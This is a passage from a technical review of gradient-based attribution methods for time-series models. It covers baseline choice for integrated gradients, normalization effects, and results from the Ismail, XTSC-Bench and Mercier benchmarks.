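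They made this baseline fail with a shift that differed from pixel to pixel. When they added a checkered pattern to every image and again corrected the biases, the pattern appeared in the maps of input × gradient and of IG with either baseline. In another test, they started with a hand-drawn cat and calculated which shift would make input × gradient produce the drawing for one particular digit. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 per pixel so that the digit remained visible, and the resulting maps showed a cat. SmoothGrad does not help, because it inherits the behaviour of the method whose maps it averages.

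Sensors often have different offsets, so a patterned shift can occur in a multivariate signal without ill intent. If only $a$ gains 5 volts, the samples are (5.3, 0.1), and zero-baseline IG gives about (0.393, 0.007). Using the lowest value in the whole dataset as the baseline gives the same result if that value comes from the other channel and is still 0. A separate baseline for each channel, here (5, 0), restores (0.3, 0.1). IG passes all of these tests if the baseline receives exactly the same shift as the input. The two baselines that failed use a single value throughout, so they can't match a patterned shift.

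The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against input × gradient than against IG. They also give a reason to be careful with default settings, because a misleading map is harder to spot for a signal than for an image of a digit, where a cat in the map is clearly wrong. Kindermans and colleagues make this point about audio. Löffler and colleagues cite the shift result as a reason to test attribution methods on many kinds of time series. They also suggest that IG's below-average faithfulness in their removal test may come from its user-defined baseline.

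### Scoring a missing signal

Some models have to react when a signal disappears. Consider a detector for sensor dropout,

$$h(a) = \max(0,\ 1 - a)$$

which returns 0 for a normal reading of 1 and raises the alarm with an output of 1 when the reading falls to 0. At $a = 0$ the slope is −1, so saliency is 1. Input × gradient and zero-baseline IG both give 0, as they do for any reading of zero. With a baseline of 1, the reading has moved by −1 along a slope of −1, and IG gives a score of 1, the full size of the alarm.

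The zero-baseline map passes the completeness check, since the scores should add up to $h(0) - h(0) = 0$. A partial dropout gives an even stranger result. At a reading of 0.05, the alarm is 0.95 and zero-baseline IG gives −0.05, as if the reading were slight evidence against a dropout. The negative score is correct because IG is comparing the reading with a completely dead sensor.

The same problem occurs with images. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* notes that IG maps with a black baseline mostly fail to highlight dark objects, and *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the example of a dark lesion that receives no importance. In signals, the affected readings might come from a pause between heartbeats or a stopped motor. If the user has standardized the data, a zero baseline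 is the channel's average, so average readings get no score.

IG gives a score of zero to any input value that equals the baseline, so a user has to choose a baseline where a zero score makes sense. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and for which the model's output is close to zero. For the dropout detector these conditions conflict, because an empty signal produces the largest possible output. Checking the output at the baseline would reveal this problem, but a low output doesn't guarantee that the baseline contains no signal. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of something else can reduce a network's "elephant" score to zero, and IG maps from such a baseline would contain traces of the picture.

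### Zero, mean, noise and real recordings

A zero baseline is sensible when zero has a physical meaning. In *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (Franz, Duthé and colleagues, 2026), a convolutional network identifies damage to a beam that carries a model wing, using 1.5 seconds of data from 37 pressure sensors on the wing. The researchers compared three baselines. The first was all zeros, which represented a wing with no air flowing over it. The second kept only each channel's fluctuations around its average, and the third kept only the average.

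IG multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, so the second choice of baseline measures the effect of each channel's level, and the third measures the effect of its movement over time. If the weak event's two samples are the whole recording, its mean is 0.2. With a baseline of (0.2, 0.2), IG gives (0.1, −0.1), which sums to zero because the detector returns 0.4 for both the recording and the baseline. With the recording minus its mean, (0.1, −0.1), as the baseline, IG gives (0.2, 0.2). The two maps add up to the zero-baseline map, (0.3, 0.1), as they always do for a linear model. In a deep network they generally do not, so a user who wants to separate level from movement has to compute both.

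With the zero baseline, Franz and colleagues found that three neighbouring sensors at the wing's front edge dominated the map of an undamaged beam. Two of them had three bursts of mostly positive scores, which the researchers interpret as a response to cyclic patterns in the signal rather than only to its average. This evidence is mainly qualitative because the recordings start at different points of the vibration cycle, which made their maps hard to average. The researchers also standardized each recording before feeding it to the network. If they applied the zero baseline after that step, it represented an average pressure rather than still air.

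Zero often doesn't represent an absence of information. For data on cancer patients, *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) uses the average patient in the training set as the baseline, because a patient without any information makes little sense. A score then describes a departure from that average. For signals, averaging each time step over the training set works best if the recordings are aligned. Otherwise peaks and troughs cancel, and the average approaches a flat line. If each channel has been standardized, as is usual, that line is at zero, so the mean baseline is the same as the zero baseline.

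A noise baseline isn't flat, so it doesn't hide average readings as a flat baseline at the average would. Since any single noise signal is arbitrary, users can compute IG from several and average the maps. The averaged scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for noise, which may not be zero. If both baseline samples of the detector are Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average output for noise is about 0.056, and the scores of the weak event add up to 0.344 instead of 0.4. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* argues that random noise is unlike anything in the training data, and questions whether any baseline can be both consistent across inputs and close to real data.

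Using a real recording as the baseline avoids that objection. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, argue that an all-zero ECG doesn't correspond to any physiological state, whereas cardiologists routinely compare an ECG with one taken at rest. They trained a network to recognise physical exertion and used a recording of the person sitting as the baseline. But if the two recordings start at different points of the heartbeat, IG compares a peak in one with a flat stretch in the other, and the resulting scores don't reflect exertion. Halfway along the line between the two recordings, the network also receives a signal with two half-height peaks per beat.

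Their solution is to shift the resting ECG by up to one heartbeat and keep the shift $s$ that fits best:

$$s = \arg\max_{p} \left|\sum_{k} t_k\, b_{(k+p) \bmod P}\right|$$

where $t$ is the recording to explain, $b$ the resting ECG and $P$ the length of one beat in samples. With this baseline, the highest scores fell on the P and T waves, the smaller bumps before and after the main spike of a heartbeat. Two weaknesses follow from the formula. The absolute value allows a shift at which the resting ECG resembles the target upside down. And since the heart beats faster during exertion, a single shift can align one beat while the following ones drift apart.

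The effect of the choice of baseline depends on the model and on how much detail the user reads from the map. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026), a study of depression, found similar channel rankings with two different baselines.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a much larger effect on 500 photographs. On a removal-based measure where higher is better, IG scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. GIG, a variant that follows a different path, scored 0.254, 0.332 and 0.288 with the same baselines. GIG was well ahead with the zero baseline but slightly behind with the blurred one, so a benchmark that uses only one baseline could rank either method higher. For signals, the natural counterpart of a blurred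 copy is a smoothed version of the recording, but these results do not show how well that would work.

### Forecasters that remove and restore the scale

Many forecasting networks rescale every series before processing it. The most common technique is reversible instance normalization (RevIN), which subtracts the mean $\mu_x$ of the input window, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_x$, and reverses both steps after the network $f_\theta$ has made its forecast:

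$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x - \mu_x}{\sigma_x}, \qquad F(x) = \sigma_x f_\theta(\tilde{x}) + \mu_x$$

The full version of RevIN also has two learned constants, but Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, found that these made almost no difference to accuracy. When they forecast 24 steps of electricity use from 168 past steps, the mean squared error was 0.93 with RevIN and 23.55 with a single mean and scale for the whole training set. On road traffic, RevIN was slightly worse, at 7.30 compared with 6.51. They also caution that RevIN hides a series' level and scale from the network, although these may help to predict what comes next.

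The consequences for attribution are derived here from the formulas and are not a finding of their paper. Multiplying the series by a positive number $c$ multiplies $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ by $c$ and leaves $\tilde{x}$ unchanged, so $F(cx) = cF(x)$. The same scaling property made input × gradient equal to zero-baseline IG in ReLU networks without biases. Here it holds for any differentiable network inside the two steps, including one with biases, sigmoids or attention, because the network receives the same $\tilde{x}$ for every $c$. A user can therefore compute the forecaster's zero-baseline IG map from a single gradient, and its scores add up to the forecast.

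Inputs that RevIN does not rescale, such as the hour of the day, break the equality. The small constant $\epsilon$ that software adds to avoid dividing by zero also breaks it, but very slightly. In *FreDN* (2025), a forecasting model that uses RevIN, both steps contain $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$ in place of $\sigma$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.00001 and the series has a standard deviation of 1, this matters only in roughly the first 1% of the line, but for a nearly flat series it can matter along the whole line.

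RevIN does not solve the offset problem. With RevIN, adding 5 to every value of a series raises its forecast by 5 with no change to the model, so the forecast's derivatives with respect to that series add up to 1. Input × gradient then divides the extra 5 among the time steps in proportion to their derivatives, which can change their ranking.

### Classifiers that standardize each series

A classifier may standardize each series in the same way but has no scale to restore afterwards. Its output is then the same for $x$ and $cx$. The results below also follow from a direct calculation. Since stretching the series does not change the output, the slope in that direction is zero:

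$$\sum_t x_t\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_t} = 0$$

The sum on the left is the total input × gradient score, which is zero for every recording regardless of the classifier's confidence.

Suppose a class's score is the standardized value of the last of three samples, and the series is (1, 2, 6). The score is 1.39, and input × gradient gives about (0.044, −0.110, 0.066). Adding 5 to every sample gives (6, 7, 11). The standardized series and the score stay the same, but input × gradient becomes (0.265, −0.386, 0.121), and the highest attribution moves from the last sample to the first.

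Kindermans and colleagues suggest that normalizing the data before computing attributions would have made many methods pass their tests. That works if the attributions are computed for the normalized data, but not if the normalization is part of the model and the attributions are computed for the raw readings, as in this example.

Zero-baseline IG is worse off, because the line leads to a series that the classifier cannot standardize. At the point $\alpha x$ the gradient is $1/\alpha$ times the gradient at $x$, so it grows without limit near the baseline, and the integral is infinite wherever input × gradient is not zero. A computer still returns a finite answer. With $m$ equally spaced points ending at the input, it is

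$$\text{IG}_t = \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}\right) x_t\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_t}$$

which is about 4.5 times input × gradient for 50 steps and 5.2 times for 100. Other ways of placing the points give other factors. More steps therefore never make the scores settle down. They also leave the ranking the same as that of input × gradient, at many times the cost.

The constant $\epsilon$ makes the integral finite but hard to compute. With the same values as before, the standardized signal reaches 98.8% of its full size at the first of 50 points, so the sum misses nearly all of the change. If the rest of the classifier is linear, the scores total only about 3% of the difference in output between the recording and the baseline. Checking completeness exposes this error. The simplest remedy is to standardize the series first and apply IG to the part of the model that follows.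 The zero baseline then represents a flat series, and the scores describe each sample's distance from the mean of its own recording.

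## Synthetic series with planted signals (Ismail and colleagues, 2020)

Nobody can work out the correct attribution map for a trained network by hand. Researchers can instead generate synthetic recordings, plant the signal that separates the classes in chosen cells, and check whether a map gives those cells high scores. Ismail and colleagues built such a benchmark, which several later studies have reused. They tested saliency, IG and eight other methods, but not input × gradient.

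### The recordings and the networks

Each recording has 50 channels and 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. Ismail and colleagues filled these cells with background values from one of seven processes. In the simplest, every value is independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. In an autoregressive process, each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise, so the series drifts. The others include a noisy sine wave and a process in which each value depends non-linearly on the previous ten. They then planted the signal by adding 1 to chosen cells in positive-class recordings and subtracting 1 from chosen cells in negative-class recordings.

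Ten layouts determine which cells carry the signal. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Corrada Bravo and Feizi, 2021) lists their sizes. The *Middle* layout has a block of 30 steps by 30 channels, which covers 36% of the grid, and *Small Middle* has one of 15 by 15, which covers 9%. *Rare Time* uses 40 channels for only 6 steps, like a brief anomaly, and *Rare Feature* uses 6 channels for 40 steps. Each of these four also has a version in which the block moves from one recording to the next. In the last two, the class depends on the position of a 20-by-20 block in time or among the channels, respectively. Combining the ten layouts with seven processes gives 70 datasets.

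Ismail and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the synthetic series. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the series one step at a time and carries a memory forward. An LSTM with input-cell attention can access the inputs of several time steps at once. A temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides filters along the time axis, and a Transformer uses attention to combine information from all time steps. The results cover only networks with an accuracy above 95%, so each must have used at least some of the planted cells.

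### Scoring a map

In these maps, scores fall roughly exponentially down the ranking, so neighbouring cells in the ranking may have very different scores. Ismail and colleagues therefore remove cells by their share of the total score $R$. They go down the ranking until the cells hold 10% of the total, replace those cells, measure the network's accuracy, and repeat for 20%, 30% and so on. The replacement values come from the process that generated the background, so a removed cell looks like ordinary background instead of an unfamiliar zero. However, no training recording contained a half-emptied block, so that pattern is still unfamiliar to the network.

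The same share of the total score can cover different numbers of cells. If a map spreads its score evenly, the top 10% of the score covers 250 cells. If it puts half its score into 25 cells with equal scores, the top 10% covers only 5. Accuracy at a given share therefore partly reflects how evenly the scores are spread. The procedure also needs non-negative scores. With the signed scores 3, 1 and −2, the total is 2, and the first cell holds 150% of it.

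At each step, Ismail and colleagues also compare the top cells with the planted ones. As their supplement explains, they weight precision and recall by score:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{\text{top and planted}} R}{\sum_{\text{top}} R}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{\text{top and planted}} R}{\sum_{\text{planted}} R}$$

Suppose the scores of the top cells add up to 10, with 8 of that in planted cells, and the scores of all planted cells add up to 16. Precision is then 0.8 and recall is 0.5. The published figures are the areas under the precision and recall curves over all removal steps. As a control, the researchers picked a method at random and shuffled its scores.

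If a map puts its entire score into one planted cell of the *Middle* block, its precision and weighted recall are both 1, even though it gives no score to the other 899 planted cells. Weighted recall therefore doesn't measure the share of planted cells that a map highlights.

### Saliency and IG on the four networks

In the 2020 results, the type of network had the largest effect on precision and recall, and the attribution methods did not differ clearly. Those results appear mainly as box plots that pool many conditions. The supplement by Ismail, Corrada Bravo and Feizi gives numbers for each layout and network, which makes a paired comparison possible. Averaged over the ten layouts, the differences from the random control for ordinarily trained networks are:

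| Network | Precision, saliency | Precision, IG | Recall, saliency | Recall, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.112 | −0.083 | −0.017 | 0.062 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.061 | 0.188 | 0.075 | 0.185 |
| TCN | 0.106 | 0.233 | 0.126 | 0.191 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | 0.061 | 0.102 | 0.182 |

IG scored higher than saliency on both measures in all 40 combinations of network and layout, but changing the network affected the scores more than changing the method. IG's average precision differs by 0.316 between the LSTM and the TCN, while IG and saliency differ by at most 0.13 within any one network.

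Two features of the data favour IG. First, IG multiplies by the input, and planted cells have larger absolute values, averaging 1.17 against 0.80 for other cells in recordings with a Gaussian background. Multiplying even a random gradient by the input would therefore make the planted cells' scores 46% larger on average. Second, the zero baseline suits these recordings very well because it equals the average of the unplanted cells and lies halfway between the two classes. IG might do worse on sensor data with an arbitrary offset. Input × gradient would share the first advantage, so it might also have beaten saliency, but the benchmark doesn't show whether it would.

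On the LSTM, both methods had lower precision than shuffled scores in every layout. This is probably because an LSTM's gradient shrinks as it passes back through the time steps, so the last steps get the highest scores. In the *Middle* layout, those steps contain only background. *What about the Latent Space* (2023), a study of simulated series with other kinds of signal, also reports this vanishing saliency in recurrent networks.

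How a network is trained also matters. Saliency guided training, the subject of the 2021 paper, trains the network to give nearly the same output when cells with small gradients are replaced. On the TCN, this raised saliency's average precision over the control from 0.106 to 0.169 and IG's from 0.233 to 0.291, but on the Transformer IG's fell from 0.061 to 0.044. All these networks had a test accuracy of 99% or 100%, so accuracy does not reflect these differences. SmoothGrad, which made maps of handwritten digits more stable and more faithful, did not help on the ordinarily trained TCN. Its average precision there was 0.089, slightly below plain saliency's.

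### A steep fall in accuracy

The removal test and the planted cells often favoured different methods. On the TCN, Ismail and colleagues found that removing cells in the order of saliency or SmoothGrad lowered accuracy fastest on every dataset. Yet the methods with the steepest falls usually had the lowest precision and recall. Their figures for the *Middle* layout include Deep SHAP, a Shapley-based method that averages over several baselines:

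| Method, on the TCN | Area under accuracy curve (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 64.0 | 0.300 | 0.451 |
| Saliency | 64.9 | 0.328 | 0.457 |
| Deep SHAP | 68.3 | 0.344 | 0.452 |

The accuracy curves rank the three methods in the reverse order of precision. With the LSTM, the accuracy curves of all methods looked much like that of the random control. With the TCN, saliency does better than IG on the removal test but worse when scored against the planted cells.

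### The right time steps but the wrong channels

When Ismail and colleagues scored time steps and channels separately, the maps identified time steps much better than channels. At a time step that contained the signal, the maps typically highlighted nearly every channel, whether or not it carried the signal. In *Rare Time*, for example, they marked the correct 6 steps but did not distinguish the 40 channels with the signal from the 10 without it.

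To find the cause, the researchers arranged the same data in different ways before giving it to the networks. A convolutional network that treated the whole grid as an image produced maps that highlighted the planted block. So did a TCN that received the data as one long channel. Splitting the data into just two channels made the TCN's maps harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that the maps fail when the input has both a time axis and a channel axis, but call the mathematical mechanism an open question. They also warn against simply treating time series as images, which is often impractical and can make the model less accurate.

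A map may highlight the right minute but the wrong sensor, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know which sensor caused an alarm.

### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since the maps were better at finding time steps, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the time steps first and the channels second. Temporal saliency rescaling (TSR) can be added to any attribution method:

1. Compute the ordinary map of the recording.
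2. Set all channels at one time step to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over all cells. The total is the step's time score. Repeat this for every time step.
3. For each step with a time score above a threshold $\alpha$, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the map in the same way. This gives the channel scores. Steps below the threshold get channel scores of zero.
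4. Multiply each time score by the corresponding channel score.

Published versions of the algorithm differ in step 3. One sets a single cell to zero, as described here, while another sets the channel to zero for the whole recording. Two implementations of TSR can therefore return different maps.

TSR measures changes in the map, not directly in the output. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so with saliency, masking never changes the map and TSR gives every cell a score of zero, even where plain saliency was correct. TSR with saliency can work well when the output is a class probability $p$. With two classes, the gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the class scores. If masking a time step lowers $p$ from 0.999 to 0.9, $p(1-p)$ grows about 90-fold, and so does the whole map if the gradient of the score difference stays the same. A large change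 in the map then reflects a large change in the output, so TSR with saliency behaves much like a removal test.

On the TCN, TSR improved saliency on every measure that Ismail and colleagues reported:

| | *Middle*, saliency | *Middle*, with TSR | Moving block, saliency | Moving block, with TSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.328 | 0.381 | 0.229 | 0.326 |
| Recall | 0.457 | 0.471 | 0.394 | 0.456 |
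| Area under accuracy curve | 64.9 | 62.2 | 95.35 | 84.0 |

The comparison does not include IG. In the separate 2021 runs, IG's precision on the TCN exceeded saliency's by 0.156 in the *Middle* layout and by 0.165 with the moving block. Switching to IG may therefore have gained more than adding TSR, although the figures come from different experiments. In example maps, TSR visibly improved most methods but not SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP. Both add random noise, so two maps of the same recording can differ even without masking.

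TSR requires a lot of computation. For $T$ time steps and $N$ channels, it needs about $T + T(1-\alpha)N$ maps, where $\alpha$ now stands for the fraction of time steps that the second stage skips. With 50 steps, 50 channels and 90% of the steps skipped, this comes to 300 maps, which take 300 forward and backward passes with saliency but 15,000 with 50-step IG. A version that scores whole time steps and whole channels independently needs only 100 maps. In the published reviews of the paper by Ismail and colleagues, one reviewer criticised the lack of guidance on choosing the threshold, and another called the method computationally demanding and not novel.

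Islam and Fox (2024) extend the idea to forecasting in *WinTSR*. They combine the scores of past time steps with the scores of individual inputs, and compare the method with 10 others on five types of model. They criticise earlier evaluations for relying on simple synthetic datasets and custom-built networks.

### XTSC-Bench repeats the test

In *XTSC-Bench*, Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023) tested TSR on 60 multivariate and 60 single-channel datasets generated by the same recipe. They trained a convolutional network and a small LSTM on each dataset, kept the models with accuracy above 90%, and applied saliency, SmoothGrad, Gradient SHAP and an occlusion method with and without TSR. They did not test IG or input × gradient.

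The gain from TSR reported in 2020 did not generalize. Höllig and colleagues took as many top-ranked cells as there were planted cells in the recording and measured how many of them were planted. On this measure, the methods did slightly better without TSR on both kinds of data. Results were mixed for the share of the total score that fell on planted cells. On single-channel data, TSR raised this share for saliency but lowered it for Gradient SHAP. Maps with TSR were slightly simpler, with the score concentrated on fewer cells.

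The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because the 2020 table covers one type of network and two layouts, while the XTSC-Bench results are averages over many datasets and two other networks. On multivariate data, Höllig and colleagues found that gradient methods without TSR located the signal slightly better in the convolutional network than in the LSTM, and that this advantage disappeared with TSR. No method consistently beat plain saliency and occlusion across their tests of location, faithfulness, stability and simplicity. TSR is therefore worth trying on a particular network but is a poor default.

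All methods also scored lower as the planted region became smaller, partly because of how the score is calculated. A random ranking finds planted cells in proportion to their number, so its expected score is 36% for the *Middle* block and 9% for the small one. Scores from different layouts can be compared only after subtracting this chance level, as Ismail and colleagues did by using a random control.

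### Planted cells and used cells

The benchmark records where the researchers planted the signal, but not which cells the network uses. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, object that a network may need only some of the planted cells and may also use cells outside the planted region. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge the first possibility. With a Gaussian background, a classifier that adds up $n$ planted cells has an error rate of $\Phi(-\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Nine of the 900 cells in the *Middle* block are therefore enough for an accuracy of 99.9%.

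Weighted recall can still reach 1 if a network uses only nine planted cells and the map gives nonzero scores only to those. The count of top-ranked cells in XTSC-Bench penalizes such a map more, because the other 891 of the top 900 cells all score zero and are ranked in arbitrary order.

Cells outside the block are a problem for both measures. In the layout where the block comes early in the first class and late in the second, a network could use only the early position and predict the second class whenever that position is empty. A faithful saliency map for a recording of the second class would then highlight the empty early cells, and the benchmark would count every one of them as a mistake. The same network and method would get a perfect score on a recording of the first class.

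In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer and colleagues (2025) examine such differences between classes in removal tests. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions* (2025) uses synthetic series with signals planted at known times and compares two scores for each class. One measures how much removing the important points worsens predictions, and the other measures how well the map finds the planted points. The two scores can disagree even for a perfect map of a perfect classifier, because a planted point may be redundant.

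Turbé and colleagues also object that the signal is a constant shift, which a network can detect from the average level alone. In the *Middle* layout with a Gaussian background, reordering the time steps of every recording in the same way would not make the task harder for a model that adds up the right cells. The order of events matters in most real tasks, and Turbé and colleagues built their own synthetic dataset in which the network has to learn such dependencies. A reviewer of the benchmark had already complained that most of the data resembled images with one axis labelled "time". NeurIPS, which published the benchmark, accepted in its summary of the reviews that the results might not carry over to real data, but saw value in a "unit test" for attribution methods. That use seems fair, because a method that cannot find a large constant shift in a highly accurate network deserves suspicion,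 though one that passes may still fail on real data such as an ECG.

### Classes that differ in frequency

Sometimes no set of cells would be a correct explanation. A worn bearing may vibrate at a different frequency from an undamaged one throughout the recording, so no particular moment distinguishes the two. *What about the Latent Space* tests such cases with series made of sine waves. In four of its ten experiments, the class depends on a short pattern that covers a fifth of the series. In the other six, it depends on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the dominant wave. The study tests IG and three other attribution methods, but neither saliency nor input × gradient.

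The maps were not interpretable when the class depended on one of these wave properties. A small example shows why even an exact map has this problem. Suppose a detector measures how strongly a series of $T$ samples oscillates at frequency $\omega$:

$$f(x) = \Big(\sum_t x_t \cos \omega t\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_t x_t \sin \omega t\Big)^2$$

If the series is a wave of exactly this frequency with a whole number of cycles, the derivative with respect to $x_t$ is $T x_t$, so saliency is $T|x_t|$, input × gradient is $T x_t^2$, and zero-baseline IG is $T x_t^2/2$. The IG scores add up to the output, as they should, and the input × gradient scores add up to twice the output. All three maps are highest at the peaks and troughs and zero where the wave crosses zero. Shifting the wave by a quarter of a cycle moves the high scores to the former zero crossings without changing the output. The maps are correct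 by their own definitions, but a user could easily conclude, wrongly, that the detector responds to peaks.

Low classifier accuracy makes some of the study's results hard to interpret. The LSTM reached only 52% when the class depended on phase, which is close to guessing, and the convolutional network reached 62% on the short patterns. An uninformative map in these cases may reflect a network that learned little. The frequency experiments are stronger evidence because all six types of classifier had accuracies between 91% and 97%.

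An earlier workshop paper, Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data*, suggests that IG could handle such properties if researchers redesigned it. *What about the Latent Space* recommends a more direct solution for users who already know which property matters. They can compute the frequencies first, train the classifier on them, and attribute its output to them, so that each score belongs to a frequency instead of a moment. For users who do not know which property matters, it suggests comparing the recording with a similar one from the other class. In its amplitude and phase experiments, such pairs correctly showed the differences in peak height and position.

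## All three methods on six datasets (Mercier and colleagues, 2022)

The benchmark by Ismail and colleagues used planted signals and left out input × gradient. Mercier and colleagues tested all three methods and nine others, mostly on real recordings, where nobody knows which readings a correct map should highlight. They therefore used numerical criteria such as infidelity and max-sensitivity, and also measured smoothness and compared running times.

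### The networks and the recordings

Mercier and colleagues adapted AlexNet, an image network from 2012, to one-dimensional signals. Their version has five convolutional layers, which slide learned filters along the time axis, and three dense layers. They trained it separately on six datasets:

- Anomaly: synthetic signals with 3 channels and 50 steps, in which a single extreme point can decide the class
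- CharacterTrajectories: pen movements for 20 characters
- ECG5000: heartbeats of 140 samples in five classes
- FaceDetection: brain recordings with 144 channels and 62 steps
- FordA: engine noise, 500 samples long
- UWaveGestureLibraryAll (UWave below): eight hand gestures, 945 samples long

Mercier and colleagues standardized the data to a mean of zero and used an all-zero baseline. They did not tune any method, because tuning requires knowledge of the data that users often lack. To save computation, they evaluated the maps on 100 test recordings per dataset, chosen to preserve the mix of classes.

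Five of the networks scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the full test sets in weighted F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The FaceDetection network scored only 0.60 on a two-class task, not far above guessing.

Each cell of the table gives the values for saliency, input × gradient and IG, in that order. Lower is better in every column.

| Dataset | Readings needed for 90% agreement (%) | Infidelity | Max-sensitivity | Continuity |
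|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2.379 / 2.306 / 2.359 | 0.190 / 0.189 / 0.117 | 0.118 / 0.080 / 0.086 |
| CharacterTrajectories | 34 / 16 / 12 | 1.092 / 1.148 / 1.206 | 0.113 / 0.102 / 0.114 | 0.075 / 0.039 / 0.037 |
| ECG5000 | 32 / 18 / 11 | 0.817 / 0.814 / 0.826 | 0.184 / 0.071 / 0.046 | 0.144 / 0.051 / 0.061 |
| FaceDetection | 48 / 26 / 63 | 0.0014 / 0.0014 / 0.0013 | 0.100 / 0.095 / 0.042 | 0.117 / 0.062 / 0.063 |
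| FordA | 88 / 69 / 70 | 1.364 / 1.385 / 1.354 | 0.076 / 0.092 / 0.091 | 0.123 / 0.086 / 0.086 |
| UWave | 20 / 12 / 12 | 11.755 / 11.583 / 11.376 | 0.222 / 0.193 / 0.209 | 0.084 / 0.054 / 0.051 |

### Restoring the predictions

In the agreement test, Mercier and colleagues inserted readings into a signal of zeros in order of their scores and measured the share required for 90% of the network's predictions to match the original ones. On ECG5000, the share was 32% for saliency, 18% for input × gradient and 11% for IG. IG went from best to worst on FaceDetection, where it required 63% of the readings, compared with 48% for saliency and 26% for input × gradient.

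That result is hard to interpret because the FaceDetection network was weak. But guided backpropagation, which blocks negative signals on the way back through the network, needed only 2% of the readings, so the evidence for the network's predictions was not simply spread over most of the recording. IG therefore ranked many of the decisive readings low.

On Anomaly, all three methods needed 1% of the readings to reach 90% agreement. Each recording has 150 readings, so 1% is one or two, about the size of the anomaly itself. For 95% agreement, however, IG needed 3% of the readings, input × gradient 51% and saliency 76%. The two thresholds differ by only five of the 100 recordings, so a few difficult cases can change the result. With 100 recordings, an agreement of 90% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

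Input × gradient needed fewer readings than saliency on every dataset at the 95% threshold, and on all but Anomaly at 90%. This is the clearest difference between the three methods in the benchmark, but the design of the test contributes to it. Inserting a reading close to zero into a signal of zeros barely changes the output, even if the slope is steep. In a linear model, inserting a reading of 0.01 with a slope of 5 changes the output by 0.05, while inserting a reading of 2 with a slope of 1 changes it by 2. Saliency ranks the first reading higher, but input × gradient ranks the second higher. The result supports multiplying by the input to find which readings produced the prediction, with zero as the reference. It does not show that the gradient is inaccurate for small changes.

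The same mechanism may explain why accuracy sometimes rose more than expected, for example with saliency, when Mercier and colleagues inserted the readings with the lowest scores first. Readings with small gradients can have large values, and inserting them restores much of the signal's shape. Mercier and colleagues attribute the rise to noisy gradients.

Saliency may have done worse partly because its scores had no sign. Mercier and colleagues probably used the Captum library, since their names for the methods, such as InputXGradient and ShapleyValueSampling, match its class names. By default, Captum removes the sign from saliency scores but keeps it for input-times-gradient and integrated gradients. Suppose three readings contribute 2, −2.5 and 1.5 to a class score, for a total of 1, and the network predicts the class when the score is positive. Inserting the readings from the highest signed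 contribution down restores the prediction after one reading. Inserting them by absolute size puts −2.5 first and restores the prediction only after all three. If the researchers kept the defaults, part of the gap between saliency and the other two methods comes from this difference in sorting.

### Infidelity and its units

IG has the lowest infidelity on three datasets, input × gradient on two, and saliency on one, CharacterTrajectories. The margins are small. On ECG5000, the highest of the three values is only 1.5% above the lowest, and on CharacterTrajectories, where the values differ most clearly, the gap is about 10%.

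Captum's *Metrics* page addresses the unit problem that infidelity has with scores that already include the input. For these scores, the evaluator should either return selected readings to the baseline or divide each perturbation by the reading's distance from the baseline. For saliency, and for IG without the multiplication by the input, the evaluator should use the perturbation unchanged.

For the linear model $f = 3a + b$ with readings $a = 0.5$ and $b = 2$ and a zero baseline, the slopes are 3 and 1, so input × gradient and IG both give scores of (1.5, 2). If an evaluator lowers $a$ by 0.1 and raises $b$ by 0.1, the output falls by 0.2. Multiplying the scores by these changes gives a predicted fall of 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 2 = −0.05, which is a small rise. Dividing each change by its reading first gives the correct fall, 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.2. Standardizing the data does not remove the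 need for this division, because the scores still contain the readings, now in standard deviations.

The correction divides by the reading, which undoes the multiplication in input × gradient and leaves the gradient. Provided no reading equals the baseline, signed saliency and input × gradient then have exactly the same infidelity for the same perturbations, so a correctly run test with random noise cannot distinguish them. IG has the infidelity of its average gradient. Mercier and colleagues nevertheless report different values for saliency and input × gradient on five datasets. Either they did not apply the correction, or they used absolute saliency scores, or the differences come from chance in the perturbations.

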